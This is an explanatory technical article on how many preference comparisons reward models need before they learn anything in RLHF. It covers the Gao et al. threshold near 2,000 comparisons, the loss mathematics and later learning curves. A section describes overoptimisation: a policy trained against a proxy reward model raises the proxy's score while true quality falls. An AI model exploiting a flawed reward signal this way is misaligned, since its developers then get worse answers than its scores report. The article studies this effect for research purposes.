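# Thresholds in preference data below which reward models learn almost nothing

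## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what counts as learning nothing

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of comparisons showing which of two answers a person (or another AI system) preferred. They then use its scores to improve the language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference data is expensive to collect, especially in fields where only specialists can judge the answers, so it matters how a reward model behaves when it has very little. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that their reward models stayed near chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, regardless of model size. That raised the question of whether reward models in general have a data threshold, meaning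 a number of comparisons below which performance on held-out data (comparisons kept out of training) stays near chance and above which it clearly improves.

### Comparisons

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer that the judge preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the prompts were Reddit posts and the answers were summaries of them. In one post, a young man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. One summary describes him as terrified and wondering what to bring; another mentions that the pair will cycle there and that he would like some tips. A labeller picks the better summary. People often disagree about these choices, and labellers in that project agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs.

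Researchers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people make comparisons more consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Two datasets of 2,000 comparisons can hold very different amounts of information, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so 56 such rankings make about 2,000 comparisons. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, and the team had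 to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

### From a language model to a score

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a scalar head, which is a single row of weights, *w*. Multiplying *w* by the hidden state *h* at the end of the answer gives a single number, the reward r = w·h. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard design. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues used, *h* has 4,096 entries, so the head has about that many weights. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with the head. A variant that needs less compute, the linear head on frozen features, trains only *w* and leaves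 the language model unchanged. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this variant with Google's Gemma 2.

A rule from statistics, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the scores to the labels. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

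When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Training then minimises the pairwise logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label it should have predicted:

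loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is two points higher than the rejected answer's, and 2.13 when it is two points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. According to Lambert, people usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

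The lowest possible loss depends on the labels. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the expected loss is the sum of a constant, which no reward model can reduce, and a term for the gap between true and predicted preference probabilities. The constant comes from disagreement among judges. If 73% of judges would favour one answer and 27% the other in every pair, even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.58.

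### Why training starts at chance

A reward model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of −ln(1/2) = ln 2, about 0.693. This is the chance loss, and a new reward model starts at or very near it, no matter how good the underlying language model is.

Stiennon and colleagues drew the head's starting weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, so any head *w* was as likely as its opposite −*w*, which reverses every preference. Averaged over draws, accuracy is therefore 50%, no matter how much *h* contains about the quality of the answer. A single draw can be somewhat above or below 50%, for instance if its direction happens to track the length of the answer. The loss starts slightly above ln 2, because a random score difference raises the loss more when it favours the wrong answer than it lowers it when it favours the right one. For small score differences Δ, the average excess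 is about Δ²/8. A head with all its weights at zero would start at exactly ln 2.

The language model underneath a reward model may already hold much of the knowledge the task requires. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that on very small alignment datasets, describing the desired behaviour in a prompt could work better than fine-tuning. The prompt drew on knowledge the model had before it saw any preference data. Chance-level loss in a reward model is therefore weak evidence about what its language model can represent. The reward model may lack only the direction in a 4,096-dimensional space that separates good answers from bad ones.

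### What the scores are for

In this literature, the language model that writes the answers is called the policy. The simplest way to improve it with a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 2, the probability of keeping the better answer equals the reward model's accuracy on such pairs.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, the policy would drift towards text that no longer resembles anything the reward model saw in training. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score,

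R = r − β ln(π_new / π_old),

where the fraction compares the probabilities that the new and the original policy give to the same answer. The average of that logarithm over the new policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved. It is zero when nothing has changed.

For best-of-n, researchers commonly take the KL divergence to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers only 0 or 1, with equal probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly right when each possible answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include the same one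 twice.

The formula does not depend on the quality of the scores. A reward model whose accuracy is at chance moves the policy as far as a perfect one would, as long as it gives different answers different scores, but the answers get no better on average.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracing a learning curve, which plots held-out performance against the number of training comparisons, requires training many reward models on different amounts of data and then judging how each affects the policy. This is very expensive with human judges. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried a "mock" labeller, a classifier of review sentiment that stood in for people. Gao and colleagues built their whole study on this idea, replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it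 scored higher, and the researchers set aside 10,000 of these pairs for testing. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

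The substitution makes labels nearly free and the "true" quality of every answer known. A gold model that always picks the answer it scores higher also gives perfectly consistent labels, so the constant in the decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues is zero and the loss could in principle fall from 0.693 to zero. With human labels, most of that range is out of reach, so the same drop in loss is a much larger share of the possible improvement than it is with gold labels. A proxy's success in copying another network also doesn't show how many comparisons it would need to copy a panel of doctors.

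### Reading a loss near 0.693

Small gains in accuracy barely move the loss. Take a reward model that is right with probability 1/2 + e on every pair and is calibrated, meaning that it also predicts that probability. Its expected loss is

−(1/2 + e) ln(1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) ln(1/2 − e) ≈ ln 2 − 2e².

The terms in e cancel when one expands the logarithms, which leaves the square.

| Accuracy | e | Exact loss | ln 2 − 2e² |
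|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.513 |

The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time. A model with 60% accuracy is nearly halfway from chance to 72.4%, yet its loss is only 0.02 lower than at chance.

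The formula assumes equal confidence on every pair, but real models' confidence varies. A calibrated model that is certain about a tenth of the pairs and guesses on the rest also has an accuracy of 55%, but its loss is 0.624. For calibrated models, the formula therefore gives the smallest drop in loss that a given accuracy can produce, to within the small error in the table. Overconfidence raises the loss. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every choice and is right 70% of the time has a loss of about 0.93, well above chance, even though it ranks pairs as well as many working reward models do. A loss curve alone is therefore not enough to distinguish an overconfident model that has learned something from one that has learned nothing. Gao and colleagues corrected for this kind of miscalibration by rescaling their proxies' scores after training.

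### Three meanings of "threshold"

A threshold in preference data may mean a sharp statistical transition. Below some number of comparisons, the training method learns nothing that generalizes to new pairs, and just above it, performance improves sharply. Properties of the problem, such as its dimension and the noise in the labels, determine where the transition occurs. If so, accuracy and loss should both show it at the same number of comparisons, and repeated runs should roughly agree on that number. Repeating runs matters because individual runs vary. Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten copies of each reward model because both the order of the data and the head's random initialization affected the result.

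A smooth curve that starts slowly can look much the same. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises in a straight line, from 50% with no data to 60% at 2,000 comparisons and 70% at 4,000. The loss then falls by 0.005 over the first 1,000 comparisons, by 0.02 over the first 2,000 and by 0.08 over the first 4,000. A plot of the loss looks flat and then bends, though there is no abrupt change at any point. The "threshold" here is wherever the drop becomes large enough to see, so it moves when the measure or the axis changes.

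A smooth curve can also rise quickly from the start. Aouad and colleagues measured the best gold score that each proxy could achieve through best-of-n, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation. That curve has no sudden bend and is steepest at the beginning. The experiment did not test fewer than 600 comparisons, and because it used 300 per prompt, its smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

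The remaining sense is a practical minimum, the number of comparisons below which the reward model is not worth using. This number depends on the use, so a learning curve alone can't show it. Suppose that scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution. A reward model with 55% accuracy, whose loss could be as high as 0.688, would still raise the average quality of answers by 0.28 standard deviations when it picks the best of 16. A perfect one would raise it by 1.77. For a team that can generate answers cheaply, a gain of 0.28 may be well worth having. The same model would be a poor target for reinforcement learning, where the policy has many more chances to find answers that the model scores too highly. Finding a practical minimum therefore requires testing the reward model in its intended use. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does this by having its reward heads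 choose among eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two independent reward models evaluate the choices.

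## The finding of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues found the threshold incidentally while measuring overoptimisation, which occurs when a policy is trained to raise a reward model's score so far that the true quality of its answers falls. To see how this depends on the reward model, they trained proxy reward models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes. The proxies trained on the least data learned almost nothing, which the researchers reported in one paragraph and two footnotes.

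### The experiment

The experiment reused the setting of OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose prompts are instructions of many kinds. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 46% of its reward-modelling prompts asked for open-ended writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for brainstorming and 4% asked for a summary. The policies that answered the prompts were GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned for two passes on human-written answers. Most runs used one with 1.2 billion parameters.

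The gold model's labels were deterministic, so the answer with the higher gold score always won, however small its lead. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random, which gives the lower-scoring answer some chance of winning, but the results were noisier, so they went back to deterministic labels. After setting aside the test pairs, they had 90,000 comparisons for training.

The proxies were also GPT-3 models. For best-of-n, the researchers tested every combination of proxy size and dataset size. Reinforcement learning takes more compute, so they varied the amount of data for only one proxy, which had 12 million parameters.

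Proxy reward models of every size had a validation loss close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. When a proxy chose the best of 1,000 answers, its choices also got no higher gold scores than random ones until it was trained on roughly 2,000 comparisons.

### Four passes over the same comparisons

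A reward model trained on a small dataset also gets few optimiser steps, each of which updates the weights once using a batch of comparisons. Gao and colleagues used batches of 64, so one pass over 2,000 comparisons takes about 31 steps, and one pass over all 90,000 takes about 1,400. Perhaps the proxies below the threshold had enough data but too few steps.

To check, the researchers trained proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons and compared them with proxies that made one pass over 8,000. Both groups trained for 125 steps. The losses below are averages across proxy sizes. The last column gives the accuracy of a calibrated model that has the same loss and is equally confident about every pair.

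| Comparisons | Passes | Steps | Validation loss | Drop below ln 2 | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 31 | 0.6861 | 0.0070 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 125 | 0.6839 | 0.0093 | 57% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 125 | 0.6549 | 0.0383 | 64% |

Three extra passes lowered the loss by 0.002, while using 6,000 new comparisons instead lowered it by 0.031. Gao and colleagues reported "no change in gold score whatsoever" from the extra passes, whereas the new data raised gold scores substantially. The number of steps can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both groups.

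However, the control covered only datasets of 2,000 comparisons, at the edge of the flat region, so it does not show whether repetition would help a proxy trained on 500. It also used a single learning rate, the setting that determines how far each step moves the weights. Gao and colleagues list it as a multiplier of about 1/60. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a language model to answer questions using a text-based web browser, used the same kind of multiplier and explained that it is a fraction of the learning rate from pretraining. If Gao and colleagues followed that convention, a proxy of 760 million parameters had a learning rate of about 0.000004. Adam, the optimiser they used, typically moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 31 steps would change a weight by at most about 0.0001.

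For most of their reward models, Nakano and colleagues used a multiplier three times as large, and they found that it was generally the most important setting to tune. Gao and colleagues used the same value for every dataset size. A learning rate that suits 1,400 steps may be too low for 31, so the threshold might have appeared at a different number of comparisons if they had tuned the rate for each dataset size.

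### Near chance is not zero learning

The loss at 2,000 comparisons was 0.6861, only 1% below the chance level of ln 2 (0.6931), but a model that had learned nothing would be very unlikely to reach it. Such a model's expected loss is at least ln 2, and on 10,000 held-out pairs, luck would typically shift the loss of a model with this level of confidence by about 0.001. The observed drop is 0.007, so on average the proxies had learned something by 2,000 comparisons.

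It is harder to tell from the loss how much the reward models had learned. The 56% accuracy in the table is calculated by assuming that a model is equally confident on every pair. A calibrated model that was certain about 1% of pairs and guessed on the rest would have the same loss but an accuracy of only 50.5%. Gao and colleagues did not say whether they measured these losses before or after rescaling the proxies' scores, and they did not publish accuracy by dataset size.

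The published losses also fit a curve with no threshold. Between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons, the drop below ln 2 grew by a factor of 5.4. If the drop grows as a power of the number of comparisons, at this same rate from zero, the loss would be 0.692 at 500 comparisons and 0.690 at 1,000. Both would look like chance on an ordinary plot, and the equivalent accuracies would be 53% and 54%. But two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and many other curves would fit them, including one with a sharp bend at 1,900 comparisons.

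The gold scores are better evidence for a threshold than the loss is, because a small gain in accuracy barely changes the loss but improves best-of-n choices roughly in proportion. If proxy and gold scores followed a joint normal distribution, using a proxy with 54% accuracy to choose from 1,000 answers would raise the gold score by about 0.4 standard deviations. A gain that large should be visible, yet Gao and colleagues saw almost no improvement below the threshold.

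The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful here, though. Gao and colleagues proved that if a proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then answers with higher proxy scores must have higher gold scores on average. In their experiments, gold scores rose and then fell as optimisation raised the proxy score. Their main explanation is that optimisation finds answers unlike those in the training data, on which the proxy is inaccurate. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers severely tests the proxy's accuracy on such answers. A weak proxy could be right on 54% of ordinary pairs and still not improve the gold score of the chosen answer, because the answers it scores highest are the ones it scores wrongly. Results for the best of 4 or 16, at the smallest dataset sizes, would help to distinguish a proxy that has learned nothing from one that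 fails only at extreme scores.

### Did larger models need fewer comparisons?

Gao and colleagues expected the size of the proxy reward model to matter more than it did. Their largest proxy had a thousand times as many parameters as their smallest. Larger proxies ended up with better gold scores, but they did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving.

The threshold was in the same place for every proxy size, which is some evidence against the smooth curve described above. Larger proxies improved faster once they had enough data. If they had also improved faster from the start, their losses should have moved visibly away from chance with fewer comparisons. The common threshold suggests a cause that all the proxies shared, such as the gold labels, the mix of prompts or the training settings.

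In a footnote to the 2022 paper, the researchers wrote that the result "contradicts some other internal findings" and might be an artefact of their setup. They gave no details, so readers cannot weigh OpenAI's contrary evidence. In the version for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gao and colleagues removed the mention of contradictory findings but kept the warning about an artefact. Since they also located the threshold only approximately, they could easily have missed a modest effect of model size, such as a shift from 2,000 comparisons to 1,500.

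The researchers also excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, because their accuracy was near chance and they did not fit the trend for the other sizes. A plot of validation loss by size includes them beside the proxies that trained on 90,000 comparisons, so these two appear to have learned almost nothing from 45 times as much data as the others needed to start learning. The claim that size makes little difference to the threshold therefore applies only to models above some minimum size. Any developer today would start with a model far above that minimum, but the exclusion matters for the theory because it means that something besides the number of comparisons could keep a proxy at chance.

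### More data and overoptimisation

Above the threshold, additional data had two benefits. Policies reached higher gold scores, and they suffered less from overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues described both effects with simple formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score is close to

R = d(α − βd),

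and for reinforcement learning it is close to

R = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). A better reward model has a higher α, a lower β or both, so its peak is higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

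With the dataset fixed at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count. They changed less regularly with the amount of data, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for that relationship. Aouad and colleagues set out to find one in 2026. The general direction was still clear for the 12-million-parameter proxy under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

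One of their examples shows overoptimisation on a single prompt. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the 12-million-parameter proxy chooses among the policy's answers. From 10 answers it picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picks a description of a tornado as a cloud of swirling air full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rises to 0.90 while the gold score drops to −0.34. From 30,000 it picks an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

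The researchers also suspected that validation loss alone might predict how well a proxy withstands optimisation, whether a low loss came from more parameters or more data. They compared losses with gold scores for the best of 1,000 answers and found weak support for this. If it holds, a team could use held-out loss to estimate the value of collecting more comparisons, without optimising a policy each time. However, loss is a poor guide to accuracy when a reward model performs close to chance, so the method would be least reliable for the smallest datasets.

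In these experiments, a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, did not protect against a weak reward model. The policy stopped improving sooner with the penalty, but at any given distance from the original policy the gold score was the same as without it. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty's effect to ending training early, and warned that the result might depend heavily on their settings. A larger policy did not make the problem worse. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

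### One gold model and one model family

The gold model and all the proxies belonged to the GPT-3 family. Their shared architecture and similar pretraining may have made the gold model's preferences easier for the proxies to learn than human preferences would be, in which case the threshold for human labels would be higher. But it could also be lower, because the gold model has quirks and its labels are deterministic, so a proxy has to reproduce those quirks even when two answers are almost equally good. Labels from people who compare answers on one clear criterion might be easier to learn from. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it has only one source of labels.

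Gao and colleagues acknowledged that results from their synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones, partly because of correlation between reward models. The conference version adds that the method can only give a lower bound on overoptimisation, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They considered the main limitation to be that the gold labels stand in for human intent, so the experiment misses any harm caused by a mismatch between labels and what people want.

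The breadth of the prompts may matter as much as the source of the labels. If the synthetic comparisons followed the mix of tasks in the InstructGPT project, a set of 2,000 would include about 900 on open-ended writing, but only about 84 on summarisation and 70 on classification. A proxy would have to learn what makes a good answer to each kind of task, except where the same qualities matter in all of them. A hospital that collects 2,000 comparisons of discharge summaries has all of them for a single task. The threshold may therefore be lower than 2,000 in narrow domains, though the experiment did not test this.

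Gao and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that they had seen "visually similar results" in the WebGPT environment. They published no numbers, and the remark refers to their results in general, so it is unclear whether it includes the threshold. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT reward models on different fractions of their human comparisons and found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the equivalent accuracy rose by about 4 points per doubling between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons. Disagreement in the human comparisons could account for some of this difference, because it limits how accurate a reward model can become. The WebGPT figure is an average trend, so it does not show whether accuracy was flat at the smallest dataset sizes.

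## What later learning curves show at small data sizes

If reward models in general need about 2,000 comparisons before they learn anything, other researchers' learning curves should also start flat, even with different models and labels. Most published curves begin with several thousand comparisons, so they can't show what happens below 2,000. The few that begin lower show reward models learning from 500 to 1,000 comparisons, although they don't rule out a threshold at a few hundred.

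### A gold-model experiment that starts at 600 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues came closest to repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and about a third of them concerned coding. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sorted 600 answers into 300 pairs, which made 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained each proxy for one pass, in batches of 600.

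To test a proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured the gold scores of its best-of-n choices for many values of n. They recorded the peak gain, which is the gain at the best-performing n. Unlike the best-of-1,000 scores that Gao and colleagues reported, the peak gain also shows the benefit of a proxy that helps only when it chooses among four or sixteen answers.

The curve described earlier, a + b√(ln M) with fitted constants a and b, fit all three proxies well. Its R², the share of the variation explained, was 0.992 for the smallest proxy, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. For the smallest proxy, formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to √M or M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571.

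On the fitted curve, about a fifth of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes before 2,000:

(√ln 2,000 − √ln 600) / (√ln 300,000 − √ln 600) = (2.757 − 2.529) / (3.551 − 2.529) = 0.22.

If there were a threshold at 2,000, this share would be close to zero. The exact formula makes little difference, since plain ln M fits the smallest proxy almost as well (R² = 0.990), and under it 19% of the rise comes before 2,000.

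### How far the fit rules out a flat start

A high R² is weaker evidence against a threshold than it seems. Each fit used ten dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, the researchers spaced them evenly on the √(ln M) scale, so the lowest three were near 600, 1,100 and 2,000. If the gain were flat across those three and then rose linearly on the same scale, a straight line fitted to all ten points would still have an R² of 0.964. If the gain were flat only up to 1,100, R² would be 0.991.

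The results for the two smaller proxies count against a flat start that lasts until 2,000. The formula leaves only about 1% of their variation unexplained, compared with the 3.6% it would leave if the curve were flat until 2,000. The largest proxy's 2.8% is weaker evidence. None of the fits can rule out a flat start that ends near 1,100. In a second set of runs with noisy labels, R² was between 0.95 and 0.96, no better than the formula would achieve on a curve that was flat until 2,000.

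The runs at the low end of the curve also involved very little training. The run with 600 comparisons took a single optimiser step on answers to two prompts, and a run with 1,800 took three steps on answers to six prompts. Prompts, steps and comparisons all increase together, so the curve can't show which of them produced the improvement. It is also weak evidence about what happens when a team labels one pair of answers for each of 600 prompts. If a proxy improves after one step on two prompts, it has probably learned something that good answers to most prompts share, such as a suitable length or format.

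If the proxies trained by Aouad and colleagues really had improved after three steps, the small weight changes caused by a low learning rate can't alone explain the threshold in the earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, so three steps of their optimiser would move a weight by roughly 0.00003 at most, less than the 0.0001 or so that 31 steps could have moved a weight in the earlier experiment. But the newer runs averaged each step over 600 comparisons instead of 64, which makes its direction more reliable.

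The constant a is a free parameter, so a good fit is compatible with any gain at 600 comparisons, including none. The peak gain can hardly fall below zero, because choosing from a single answer gives a gain of zero by definition. With 128 test prompts, a proxy that scored answers at random could gain or lose about 0.09 standard deviations by luck when it picks one answer from 8,192. Taking the best result over many values of n makes some of that luck look like a gain.

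Finally, peak gain and validation loss are different measures, so the same models could show rising gain and flat loss. The results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues on gold scores, which stayed flat in their experiment as well as validation loss.

### What the theorem allows

Aouad and colleagues derived the √(ln M) formula from a theorem, which would help at the low end if it guaranteed some gain from small datasets. The theorem imagines a stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The dataset contains labels for M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. A policy sees the labels and the admissible answers, then picks one. Compared with a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its average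 gain satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the policy's KL budget, the furthest it may move from the base policy.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound. For the KL budget, it uses an inequality from information theory: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the base policy, R is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

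gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about any others, so the expected reward of those others is μ. No method can do better than to pick the best admissible answer in the dataset, which contains at most 2pM admissible answers on average. The expected maximum of m normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln m). The same minimisation over t, allowing for a fallback to an answer outside the dataset, gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

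This is a ceiling, so it would also hold for a reward model that learned nothing from its first 2,000 comparisons. With p = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations at 600 comparisons, 4.1 at 2,000 and 5.2 at 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-designed dataset can come within a constant factor of the ceiling. One such dataset contains comparisons of every pair among √(2M) answers, or about 63 answers for 2,000 comparisons, which gives their complete ranking. The guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 3,200 comparisons if p is 0.05. This minimum is a condition of the proof and doesn't show that real reward models fail with fewer comparisons.

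The theorem also leaves out generalisation, which makes reward models useful. In its model, comparing two answers gives no information about a third answer that appears in no comparison, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned to new text. The test prompts in the experiment were all new, so a literal reading of the theorem would predict almost no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The evidence on small datasets therefore has to come from the experiment.

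In practice, the theorem suggests letting the KL budget grow with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n with large n, the usual estimate of the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M. If a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons works best when choosing among 16 answers, a team could try about 160 answers after 10,000 comparisons. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule gives only the rate of growth, and the team has to find the starting point by testing.

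### Curves that start too late

The older sweeps used human labels but began with larger datasets. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

A slope that gentle implies a much steeper one earlier. If a model with 65% accuracy at 8,000 comparisons lost 1.1 points with each halving of the data, it would still be at about 63% with 2,000 and slightly above 50% with just one. Since one comparison can't teach a new reward model much, most of the improvement must have come before 8,000, at a faster rate. The sweep can't show whether that improvement came gradually or all at once.

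The same applies to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For reward models trained on comparisons of how helpful a chatbot's replies were, they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 ln(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons (taking their "log" to be the natural logarithm). For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, this gives 71.5% at 80,000 comparisons and 66% at 2,000. They didn't state the smallest size behind the fit, since they traced accuracy while each model worked through the data once. More importantly, their models had a head start, because they had already trained on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. A curve that begins after such training can't show how a reward model learns from nothing.

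*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a study from Apple and Stanford, compared four public preference datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 examples, using reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gain from more data varied by dataset. SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful requests, had the highest average gain, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, and larger models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones. The smallest subsets the paper discusses are 10,000 examples or a tenth of a dataset, which is about 3,000 examples for the smallest dataset.

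More data did not always raise scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and sometimes lowered them. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF produced a better score than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the dataset Bai and colleagues released. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will perform unless the comparisons resemble its intended use.

### Curves that start below 2,000

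The clearest evidence from human-labelled data comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They fine-tuned OPT-13B, an open language model, on comparisons of Reddit summaries and measured how often it predicted people's choices on validation data.

| Training comparisons | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.4% | 2.2 |
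| 1,000 | 67.2% | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 73.4% | 1.9 |

With 1,000 comparisons, half the supposed threshold, the model reached 67% accuracy, eight standard errors above chance. That is substantial, because the annotators agreed with one another only 70% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 4 points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 comparisons and by under 3 between 1,000 and 5,000, which fits the argument that curves are steeper at the low end. But the result at 100 is indistinguishable from chance, and there are no measurements between 100 and 1,000, so the results are also consistent with a sharp transition at, say, 300 comparisons.

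This reward model also had an advantage over the standard design, which adds a scalar head with random weights. Scheurer and colleagues asked the language model whether a summary was excellent and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, so training could build on what the model had already learned about summaries. They tested a scalar head only at 5,000 comparisons, where it reached 71.8%, within the margin of error of the other design. We therefore don't know whether it would have done as well at 1,000.

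The model may have learned something simple. In a separate test, people compared summaries picked by reward models with randomly chosen ones. Summaries picked by the model trained on 5,000 comparisons won 63.3% of the time, while those picked by a rule that always chose the longest won 65.0%. A model can learn to prefer longer summaries from few comparisons, so its accuracy at small data sizes can come from a feature like length.

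The choice of judges mattered more than the amount of data. On the validation set, a model trained on 5,000 of the team's own comparisons scored 73.4%, while one trained on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues scored 68.6%. On the test set from Stiennon and colleagues, the first model scored 61.9% and the second 69.3%.

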